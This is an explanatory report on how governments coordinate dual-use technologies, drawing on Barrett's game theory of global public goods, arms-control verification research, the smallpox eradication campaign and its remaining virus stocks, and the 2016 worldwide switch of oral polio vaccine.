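# How nations coordinate the spread of beneficial dual-use technologies

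## What dual-use technologies are and why their spread needs coordination

A dual-use technology has valuable peaceful uses but can also cause serious harm, whether through weapons, accidents or side effects. Scholars of arms control often use the term more narrowly, for anything with both civilian and military applications, though almost every technology fits that definition to some degree. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also produce the explosive core of a bomb. The Chernobyl power station supplied electricity to Soviet Ukraine, but in 1986 one of its reactors exploded and scattered radioactive material across much of Europe. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that cooled the world's refrigerators for decades, but they also destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

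One country's use of a dual-use technology affects other countries. Governments have therefore negotiated over reactors, toxic chemicals, refrigerants, vaccines and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

These negotiations have had three aims. Spreading a technology means getting it to countries that lack the money or skill to use it, and the main obstacle is usually deciding who will pay for it and who will deliver it. Restraining its dangerous use means persuading a country to forgo something it could gain from, and giving its rivals some evidence that it has done so. Withdrawing a technology means getting everyone to give up something they already rely on, which is much easier when a replacement exists. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of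 a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

One technology can call for more than one of these. Health workers took smallpox vaccine to every country where the disease survived, partly so that the whole world could later stop vaccinating against it.

### Public goods without a government

Ending a disease benefits every country, including those that spent nothing on the effort. Economists call this a global public good, and they call it free riding when a country enjoys the benefit and leaves the cost to others. A state can deal with free riders within its borders because it can tax, conscript and fine, but no authority above states has those powers. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that arrangements between countries have to be self-enforcing. Countries join by choice,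 and only other countries can punish one that breaks the rules.

A threat of punishment works only if the punishment would hurt enough to deter and the countries making the threat would be better off carrying it out than letting the matter drop. Barrett's simplest case is the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. If each country cleans up only as long as the other does, a lapse by one gives the other good reason to start polluting again, and both know it. The same threat is much weaker among a hundred countries, because if ninety-nine stop cleaning up to punish one, they mostly hurt themselves. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, after the United States declined to ratify it.

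How bad the problem is depends on the good. In his book *Why Cooperate?* Barrett distinguishes five types, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his comparison of them:

| Type | What decides the result | Example | Do countries need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or one group | Deflecting an asteroid | Yes, if a group supplies it | Not normally |
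| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Eradicating a disease | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Slowing climate change | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Every country refraining | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries take part |

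A good that can be supplied by a single best effort often needs no treaty. If the country that gains most from it gains more than the whole cost, that country has reason to pay alone. Polio vaccine met this condition. An American charity funded the research for American children, and the world got the vaccines. Vaccines for tropical diseases often don't meet it, because the countries that would gain most are poor. According to figures reproduced by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 10 percent of global health research money in 2000 went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. When no country would pay alone but several would gain by paying together, they may share the cost, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

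Coordinating on a standard is even easier. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 without being threatened, because its neighbours already drove on that side.

### Why contributing does not pay, and when it does

The aggregate case is harder. Suppose each of N countries can pay 1 to contribute to a shared effort, and each contribution is worth b to every country, whether or not that country contributes. If bN > 1 > b, a contribution is worth more to the world as a whole than it costs, but worth less than that to the country that makes it.

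Suppose there are N = 100 countries, and each contribution of 1 gives every country a benefit of b = 0.05. A country that contributes gets back 0.05 from its own contribution, so it loses 0.95 by contributing, whatever the others do. If all 100 contribute, each receives 5 and ends up 4 better off, but a country that stopped contributing while the others continued would gain 4.95. Every country therefore has a reason to hold back, and if all do, none gains anything. This is a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Barrett (1999) observed that when it is played only once, the lack of a central authority prevents countries from achieving the common good.

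A treaty helps, but only to a limited extent. Barrett worked out how much in a 2016 paper, and lecture notes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), go through his analysis step by step. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then decide together whether to contribute, while outsiders decide individually and contribute nothing. Members gain from contributing only if there are more than 1/b of them. In the example, 1/b is 20, so the treaty needs 21 members.

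With 21 members, each member gains 0.05 and each of the 79 outsiders gains 1.05. No member wants to leave, because the other 20 would then gain nothing by continuing and the treaty would collapse. No outsider wants to join, because its gain would fall from 1.05 to 0.10. The world gains 84 in total, compared with 400 if everyone contributed.

In this model, more countries will join only when there is less to gain from cooperating. With b at 0.011, 91 of the 100 countries would join, but even if all 100 contributed, each would be only 0.1 better off. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett proved the general result that a self-enforcing treaty can hold together about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating are small. The model probably underestimates how willing people, at least, are to cooperate, since many players in laboratory versions of the basic game contribute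 as long as others do. It also assumes that a treaty can only collect contributions, whereas the Montreal Protocol on ozone used trade penalties to change what each country stood to gain.

The incentives are different when the result depends on the country that does least. Let each country's payoff be b times the lowest effort made by any country, minus its own effort, with b now greater than 1. Suppose b is 1.5 and each country's effort is either 1 (it acts) or 0 (it doesn't). If all act, each gets 0.5. A country that drops out gets 0, because the lowest effort is then 0 and no country benefits. If none act, each gets 0, and a country that acts alone loses 1. So "all act" and "none act" are both stable.

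No country can free ride in this game. Countries hold back because they doubt that the others will act, so a treaty that removes the doubt may need no punishments. Barrett (2012) argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that treaties are well suited to such situations, because they only have to move countries from the worse stable outcome to the better one.

Whether disease eradication is such a game depends on the disease. Suppose a country gets β from keeping the disease under control and α, which is less, from eliminating it at home while it survives abroad. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last country gets α + D from doing the same, where D is the dividend from never having to vaccinate again. If α + D is greater than β, the last country gains by finishing. If it is smaller, the last country would rather hold out even though all countries would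 be better off with the disease gone, and eradication becomes a prisoners' dilemma. The algebra leaves out the possibility that the last country is willing to act but too poor or too disordered to do so. It then needs money or outside help, and the helpers face their own free-rider problem over who provides it. Anomaly (2009), in a review with the same title as Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, complains that Barrett passes over this.

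Anomaly's larger objection is that calling a ban a public good assumes that everybody wants it. Barrett extends the idea to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, and Anomaly replies that many people have no informed opinion on these technologies and that others may see them as beneficial. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond cloning. A government that values a technology highly, or doubts that it is dangerous, will see restraint as a sacrifice, and perhaps as a rival's attempt to keep it behind, rather than as a good it is being asked to help supply.

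### Detecting cheating without disclosing secrets

Even governments that agree on the danger have to worry about secret cheating. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that inspections offered each side assurance but also gave the other a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

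Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this dilemma is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. They point out that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can usually prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspections can also make a state easier to attack, since an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to strike it.

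Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state gets W, its expected value from a conflict once armed, instead of V, what it would get if the deal broke down. On the left-hand side, S is the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses that reward if its arming succeeds, because success is visible. If the arming has not yet succeeded, the other side notices the attempt with probability τ, and the cheating state loses the reward then too. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future.

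Inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. But they may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and if the advantage is large enough, that state will be tempted to break the deal itself. If any inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating would also give away that much advantage, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three rivalries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower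 could monitor without the other's help. These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but three cases cannot establish how often the dilemma has blocked agreement elsewhere.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make it easier to check an agreement, but that a state can also use the same information for military advantage, so better instruments do not necessarily help.

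### Why some technologies are harder to control

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use. It depends on physical features such as size, whether civilian and military versions come from the same production process, how states deploy them, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

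Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect. Integration, which is how widely a country uses the technology across its economy and armed forces, affects how risky inspection is to accept. The more widespread the technology, the more an inspector might learn about things the agreement does not cover. Integration tends to be high for technologies that are cheap and serve many purposes.

To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe set out to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform in the modern era. They checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. They used a written code book to grade each one high or low on distinguishability, integration in military life, and integration in civilian life. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 yielded 29 episodes. For each episode, they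 examined which agreements states had signed or failed to sign, what monitoring the agreements contained, and, where records allowed, what officials had said about detection and disclosure.

Only satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970 combined high distinguishability with low integration, the easiest combination for arms control. The rocket case is more instructive because the technology changed category. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars credit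 better spy satellites. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that said missiles and launchers had become easier to tell apart because the rockets themselves differed.

After 1970, satellites came to serve both armies and businesses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused but could not devise a way to prove it harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle such questions only by revealing information that was too risky to disclose.

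Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. They place five cases in it: space technology since 1970, cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology led to a lasting ban on a class of weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and states have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance with it.

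The two mixed combinations allow agreements, though with some difficulty. Six episodes involved technologies that were hard to distinguish but had narrow uses. Nuclear technology is the leading example. The same plant can make both bomb fuel and reactor fuel, so inspectors need close access, but states could accept this because an inspector who sees the whole plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States did not always reach an agreement in such cases, and the missile talks of 1964 failed.

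The remaining sixteen episodes involved technologies that were easy to distinguish and widely used, most of them conventional weapons. In eight of these, states signed limits and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not require inspections, because spies could recognise a warship under construction by its guns and armour. In other cases, states allowed inspectors in but restricted where and when they could go.

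The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on judgement. When a technology scored high on one feature of distinguishability and low on another, the researchers had to decide which mattered more. With two episodes in the easiest group and five in the dead zone, deciding a few cases differently would change the pattern. The researchers also estimate the effect of technology with other causes held equal, but other causes are seldom equal in history. For instance, détente was ending as the first anti-satellite talks stalled, although the superpowers still signed a missile agreement in June 1979. Several episodes aren't evidence either way. Few states wanted limits on hypersonic vehicles, and the victors in war imposed the limits on airships and torpedoes.

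Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in software and it is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. They suggest that states regulate the use of AI instead of its possession, and accept that violations will come to light only after the damage is done. This forecast goes beyond their evidence, which leaves out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely enhance other weapons. Much of AI fits that description. The prospects for an agreement may also depend on which part of AI it covers. Daley places the large computing clusters that train advanced models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are physical installations with conspicuous needs for chips, power and cooling, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

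## Smallpox eradication, 1959 to 1980

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. It killed about a third of those who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. *40 Years without Smallpox* puts its twentieth-century death toll at 300 million. Many rich countries had eliminated the disease through vaccination by 1950, but had to keep vaccinating because an infected traveller could bring the virus back. They could stop only once every country was free of smallpox, which made eradication a weakest-link problem.

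### The Soviet proposal and the lean years

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency, and its member states set its policy each year at the World Health Assembly. *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the campaign's early years, recounts that the first Assembly named smallpox a priority in 1948. Two years later, WHO's regional office for the Americas voted to start its own campaign.

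The Soviet Union, which had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, just after returning to WHO following years of absence. Victor Zhdanov, a virologist and deputy health minister, presented the proposal to the World Health Assembly and quoted Thomas Jefferson in support. D. A. Henderson, the American physician who later directed the campaign, said in an interview that other governments were glad to have the Soviet Union back and approved the proposal by acclamation in 1959, but gave it very little money over the next seven years (Henderson and Klepac, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, 2013).

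WHO was already trying to eradicate malaria. That campaign took a fifth or more of the agency's funds, cost over $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, and failed. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed too, and WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, did not believe anyone could eradicate a disease. Some health officials also thought such campaigns harmed ordinary health services. The malaria programme ran separately from those services and paid better, so it drew away some of their best staff.

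In 1966, at the Assembly's request, Candau presented a ten-year plan for smallpox that would cost WHO $2.4 million a year. That was about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, but member states would have to pay higher dues to cover it. The Assembly usually settles matters quickly and by acclamation, but this time it debated for three days before approving the plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

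### How the campaign worked

The intensified programme began in 1967, when smallpox was still circulating in 31 countries. Its plan combined systematic vaccination with a newer method, surveillance and containment, in which health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them.

The arithmetic behind mass vaccination is simple. Suppose one infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity. The disease then dies out once the immune share of the population reaches

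1 − 1/R₀

If R₀ is 5, for instance, 80 percent of people must be immune to stop the disease from spreading. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses this threshold to define elimination within a country. But vaccinations help reach the threshold only if they produce immunity. According to the review *Smallpox*, health workers in West and Central Africa and in India had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet smallpox remained widespread because much of the vaccine was of poor quality.

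The eradication programme first needed vaccine that worked. Liquid vaccine spoiled quickly in the tropics, where refrigerators were rare. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in Britain had developed a practical way to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it could last more than a month at 37°C. Yet only a few of the 40 or more laboratories making smallpox vaccine used his process. Many either did not test their batches or tested them only by vaccinating eight or ten rabbits or people and checking that most developed a sore.

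Henderson's team arranged for a Dutch and a Canadian laboratory to test the vaccine independently. They found that perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. The team then recruited experts from major laboratories to write a production manual and advise producers in developing countries. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, supplied freeze-drying machines. By 1973 all the vaccine in use met the standard.

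A new bifurcated needle, which held a drop of vaccine between its two prongs, needed only a quarter of the usual dose, so the same supply could vaccinate more people. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate about 500 people a day. More than 95 percent of the vaccinations took effect.

To find cases, the programme asked every clinic and hospital for a weekly report, even if it had seen no smallpox. When a clinic or hospital reported a case, a team of two or three went to the area, searched for more cases and vaccinated everyone nearby. Health workers call this ring vaccination. It can break a chain of infection without first making 80 percent of a country immune, and it suited smallpox because the rash was easy to recognise and the virus had no animal host.

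India's smallpox reports passed through a hierarchy of offices, each of which might delay or alter them, and they usually arrived too late. The programme stopped waiting for them and periodically sent 130,000 health workers through whole states for ten days at a time, visiting every village and eventually every house. They aimed to reach 90 percent of houses every two months. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India found its last case little more than 18 months after the first search.

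Elsewhere, searchers went where people gathered. Ethiopians walked 10 or 15 miles to weekly markets, so teams asked about smallpox there. In Indonesia, a single worker could cover a wide area by visiting schools and holding up a picture of a child with smallpox. Henderson recalled that children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages and were happy to talk about it.

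Henderson thought that reliable vaccine and a better way of giving it mattered even more than ring vaccination, which accounts of the campaign sometimes treat as the discovery that replaced mass vaccination and ended smallpox. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated the disease before they had set up surveillance and containment. India offers stronger evidence for ring vaccination, since decades of mass vaccination had not ended smallpox there, though India had also been using weak vaccine.

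By 1973 only India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia still had smallpox. Civil war slowed the work in Ethiopia, and in Somalia officials refused to report cases until outbreaks had become epidemics. Searchers found the last naturally occurring case in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. After two more years of searching, the World Health Assembly declared in May 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated.

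### Bringing governments in

WHO could not order any country to take part or punish one that did not. This mattered little for most poor countries, because they already wanted to be rid of smallpox. Many had tried and failed, which *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) attributes to a lack of technical and managerial skill, not of incentive. Barrett estimates that eradication was worth roughly $150 million a year to India, about as much as to the United States, while completing it cost India only about $17 million more than it would otherwise have spent. The programme offered governments what they needed, which was working vaccine, equipment and people who knew how to run a campaign.

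Somalia is the exception that the incentive argument does not explain well. Its government had as much to gain from eradication as others did, but its officials still hid outbreaks. The programme responded by continuing to search, and one country's concealment could delay eradication for everyone.

The United States became involved in smallpox eradication through its work on measles. In the early 1960s American researchers tested a measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, whose government agreed to the study in return for enough vaccine for all its children. Neighbouring countries then asked for the same. Henderson, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), thought the resulting four-year plan was a mistake. He expected that countries that could not afford yellow fever vaccine at 10 cents a dose would never sustain measles vaccination at $1.75 a dose. Smallpox vaccine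 cost 1 or 2 cents. He and his colleagues proposed a joint smallpox and measles programme for 18 countries at $35 million over five years, five times what the American aid agency had expected to spend.

President Lyndon Johnson unexpectedly accepted the whole proposal as a contribution to the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. Six months into the programme, WHO called Henderson to Geneva to help write the global plan, and Candau then decided that an American should direct it. Although West Africa had some of the highest smallpox rates in the world and some of the weakest health services, it cleared the disease faster than anyone involved had expected.

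### Cold War rivals on one campaign

The two superpowers had worked together on vaccines before. Between 1956 and 1959 the American virologist Albert Sabin developed an oral polio vaccine with Soviet colleagues, including Mikhail Chumakov. They tested it on 10 million Soviet children, and eventually 100 million people under 20 received it, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) lists such scientific work with sport and the arts among the channels the two governments kept open during the Cold War.

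The Soviet Union proposed the eradication campaign and donated large amounts of vaccine, while the United States sponsored the 1966 resolution, supplied the director and gave more money than any other country. Neither had to trust the other much, because each could see whether the other's vaccine worked and whether cases were falling. Teams searching for cases in an Ethiopian market learned nothing about American or Soviet forces. The campaign also did not require either superpower to open its own territory to inspectors, as the complete nuclear test ban they had failed to agree on in 1963 would have done.

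### A bargain that was hard to fund

The campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. Foreign donors paid $98 million, about a third of the total, and the countries with smallpox paid the other $200 million.

Barrett compares the foreign money, which he rounds to $100 million, with the benefits. He takes 1967 as a baseline, a year in which smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people, and estimates that eradication has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year in illness, death and vaccination. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a permanent saving of that size is worth

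$1.35 billion ÷ 0.03 = $45 billion

which is 450 times the cost. This treats the donors' money as the whole extra cost of eradicating smallpox rather than merely controlling it. If one adds the $200 million that the affected countries spent, some of which they would have spent anyway, the ratio falls to about 150 to 1. An earlier calculation of Barrett's own gave 90 to 1. Eradication was a bargain on any of these figures.

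Rich countries gained mainly by no longer having to vaccinate. This saved money and spared people the vaccine's side effects, which killed a few of every million recipients and made many others seriously ill. The United States saved about $150 million a year, worth some $5 billion at the same discount rate. It could have paid all the foreign costs alone and still have saved 50 times what it spent. The Center for Global Development reports that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. At $150 million a year, however, 26 days of savings come to about $11 million, far less than the West African budget, so the claim must rest on a larger estimate of the savings or a narrower count of the contributions.

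In theory, the campaign should have had no trouble raising money. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1. It argues that free riding should not have threatened the campaign, because a country able to eliminate smallpox gained by doing so once the others had, and at least one rich country gained enough to pay for helping any country that could not manage it alone.

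Yet over the first seven years, cash contributions from all donors together came to less than $200,000 a year. Sweden and others eventually filled the gap, but the team that ran the campaign recalled that funds were hardly sufficient even in the last months before transmission stopped. Barrett concludes that the campaign, which may have been the greatest achievement of international cooperation, very nearly failed.

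Doubt about whether the plan would work only partly explains the small contributions, though the malaria campaign was failing at the time. On Barrett's figures, the United States would have gained on average by paying the entire foreign bill even if the chance of success had been only a little over 2 percent. Governments may not have made this calculation in 1966, because the estimate of American savings dates from 1973. But contributions stayed small even after success in West Africa had shown that eradication was possible.

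Barrett offers two other explanations. First, the United States would have gained from eradication even if it had paid the whole cost, but it could hope that others would pay, and it thought the other countries that benefited should contribute. Second, although nobody opposed eradication, the huge total gain was spread so thinly over millions of taxpayers that nobody had much reason to lobby for it.

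*Global Policy's Smallpox and Global Governance*, a student essay, describes the first of these simply as free riding. That leaves out the odd fact that one country had good reason to pay alone. The theory identifies a country willing to pay as a last resort but does not predict how long it will wait for others to pay first, and smallpox was killing over a million people a year during the wait. The lack of a lobby seems to me the more useful explanation for planning another campaign, because organisers can do something about it. The polio campaign later had Rotary International, a service club whose members gave money and pressed their governments to give.

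### Smallpox as a weapon

Eradication made any future release of smallpox more dangerous. Countries stopped vaccinating, so most people alive today have no immunity, and a smallpox weapon that would have done limited harm in 1960 could now cause a catastrophe.

The Soviet Union was developing a smallpox weapon while it donated vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation at the centre of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the Soviet military had stockpiled tonnes of smallpox virus, using a strain from India, where Soviet doctors were helping to fight the disease. His account is the main source for these quantities.

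In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, infecting ten people and killing three. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to WHO. Thirty years later Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior Soviet health official, attributed the outbreak to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea.

The eradication campaign had no way to discover the Soviet Union's preparations to use smallpox as a weapon, because its searchers looked for sick people in villages and did not search military laboratories for the virus. The Soviet Union had good reason to support the campaign sincerely, since it could save its own citizens from smallpox while preparing to use the disease against others.

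### The last stocks

Two laboratories officially hold the remaining virus: the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. The Assembly first discussed destroying these stocks in 1986, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*, and in 1996 WHO's members agreed on a plan to do it. They have put it off ever since. In 1999 WHO convened a committee to oversee research on the live virus. In 2005 the Assembly decided not to destroy the stocks yet. *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (Tanne, 2005) reported that scientists might also get permission to genetically alter fragments of the virus to test drugs and treatments.

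The sharpest public dispute came in 2011. The United States and Russia, which hold the virus, wanted to delay the decision on destroying it by five years, while Iran led a group of countries that wanted it destroyed. After two days of argument, the Assembly agreed to a three-year delay, according to a summary of press reports by KFF, an American health policy organisation. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for the virus's destruction.

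Those who want to keep the virus say that researchers still need it to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. The work has produced some results, including the antiviral drugs tecovirimat, which American regulators approved for smallpox in 2018, and NIOCH-14, which Russia approved in 2022. Member states also told WHO in 2024 that the research had helped against mpox, a related disease that had spread to many countries. Those who want the stocks destroyed reply that scientists have the virus's full genome and can make vaccine without the virus. A 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*).

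Destroying the two official stocks of smallpox virus would remove the risk of an accident at those two sites, but it would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good. In 2014, workers at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials of freeze-dried smallpox from the 1950s, and nobody knows how many others exist. In 2019, WHO acknowledged that people could make the virus from public information with common laboratory procedures. That also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because scientists who needed the virus could remake it.

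In 2024, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee advised by consensus that the laboratories should keep their stocks of the virus for research, and the Assembly agreed. The Assembly plans to review the matter in 2029, or sooner if necessary.

WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show no inspections at VECTOR between early 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, but inspectors visited again in November 2025. Inspectors check how safely the laboratories store and handle the virus, but do not search elsewhere for undeclared stocks. According to Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), American intelligence believes that Russia probably hides some virus for military use.

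The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. That March, twenty U.S. senators wrote to the government to ask whether it still accepted WHO's authority over the Atlanta stock, and whether CDC staff could still take part in inspections of the Russian laboratory, as they had before. They also warned that Russia might use the withdrawal as an excuse to stop complying. The Atlanta laboratory still admitted WHO inspectors from 27 April to 1 May, and they found nothing that needed immediate correction.

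## The worldwide change of oral polio vaccine in 2016

In 1988, eight years after it declared smallpox eradicated, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Polio is a viral infection of the gut that occasionally reaches the nerves and causes permanent paralysis, mostly in young children. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), whose partners include WHO, UNICEF, the CDC, Rotary International and the Gates Foundation, missed that deadline but has cut cases by more than 99.9 percent. Its main tool is an oral vaccine that is cheap and easy to give but very occasionally causes polio. The campaign therefore cannot finish until every country stops using it. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories took a first step by dropping one of the vaccine's three components within the same two weeks.

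### A vaccine that spreads

Sabin's oral vaccine, used on a mass scale since 1960, contains live but weakened poliovirus. The virus multiplies in a child's gut and produces immunity there, which makes the child less likely to catch polio and pass it on. The child also sheds vaccine virus, which can immunise unvaccinated playmates. The alternative, an injection of killed virus, protects the child from paralysis, but it costs more and produces too little gut immunity to stop polio from spreading where sanitation is poor, as *Evaluation of the safety, immunogenicity, and faecal shedding of novel oral polio vaccine type 2* (2023) explains.

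The weakened virus in the vaccine mutates as it multiplies. *Monitoring the Risk of Type-2 Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Emergence* (Peak, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports that a key site that keeps the type 2 vaccine virus weak reverts to its wild form in 6.5 days on average. This seldom matters where most children are immune, because the virus soon runs out of people to infect. Where few are immune, it can pass from child to child for months and become as infectious and as likely to paralyse as wild polio. Health agencies call the result circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. The vaccine is therefore most dangerous where it is used but too few children receive it.

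Poliovirus has three types, and the standard oral vaccine covered all of them. Laboratories last detected wild type 2 in 1999. After that, the vaccine's type 2 component mainly protected children against type 2 viruses descended from the vaccine itself. Between 2006 and mid-2015, circulating vaccine-derived viruses paralysed 686 people, and type 2 accounted for more than 97 percent of these cases, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) decided to replace the three-type vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3.

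### Why everyone had to stop together

When one country stops using oral polio vaccine, the timing affects other countries, whereas after smallpox was eradicated each country could stop vaccinating when it chose. Children born after a country drops the type 2 component grow up without gut immunity to type 2, and neighbouring countries still using that component will keep releasing type 2 vaccine virus that can infect them.

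An outbreak that began in northern Nigeria later showed how this could happen. In *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread*, da Silva Candido, Dellicour and colleagues (2025) found that it reached 14 countries. Most cases came in 2020. Nigeria had been using type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks, and the median estimated immunity of young children in its affected districts was 73 percent. In the other countries it was 0.3 percent, and the virus crossed their borders easily. A second large outbreak from northern Nigeria slowed at those borders after the neighbours had vaccinated too. The researchers think immunity explains the difference, but they did not test this formally.

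No government had reason to stop using the type 2 oral vaccine while its neighbours continued, and with wild type 2 gone, none had much to gain by continuing once its neighbours had stopped. Setting a common date was therefore much of what was needed to get governments to stop together. Gavi, an international fund that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, offered 73 of them support for adding the injected vaccine, and all 73 applied. GPEI helped nine middle-income countries, and India received $50 million. Manufacturers also stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk, so any government that wanted to continue would have struggled to find it. Almost all countries kept to the April date, though a few, including Egypt, changed over in May.

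After the countries changed vaccines, they faced a weakest-link problem. Immunity to type 2 poliovirus would fall everywhere, and an outbreak that one country failed to stop could spread to any of the others.

### The conditions GPEI set and missed

GPEI had drawn up conditions for going ahead with the switch. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which GPEI commissioned and the CDC paid for, compared those conditions with what happened.

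| Condition | Standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End of wild type 2 | Official certification | Met in September 2015 |
| End of lasting vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks | None before the change | Missed: Nigeria reported one on 28 April 2016 |
| Two-type vaccine | Enough for every country | Met |
| Injected vaccine | At least one dose for children in every country that used oral vaccine | Missed: 20 countries started late and at least 16 more ran out |
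| Reserve of type 2 oral vaccine for outbreaks | 750 million doses | Missed: 519 million doses, mostly still in bulk |
| Old vials | No stocks left after three months | Missed in several countries |
| Routine vaccination | Coverage up 10 percent a year in the highest-risk countries | Missed |

By 2016 GPEI had secured 233 million doses of injected vaccine, 208 million fewer than it needed. It went ahead with the change of oral vaccine anyway and gave priority for the injected doses to the countries with the worst history of outbreaks. Ghana and Angola had no such history, so they had to wait until 2018 and lost two years of protection. Later outbreaks paralysed 33 children in Ghana and 141 in Angola.

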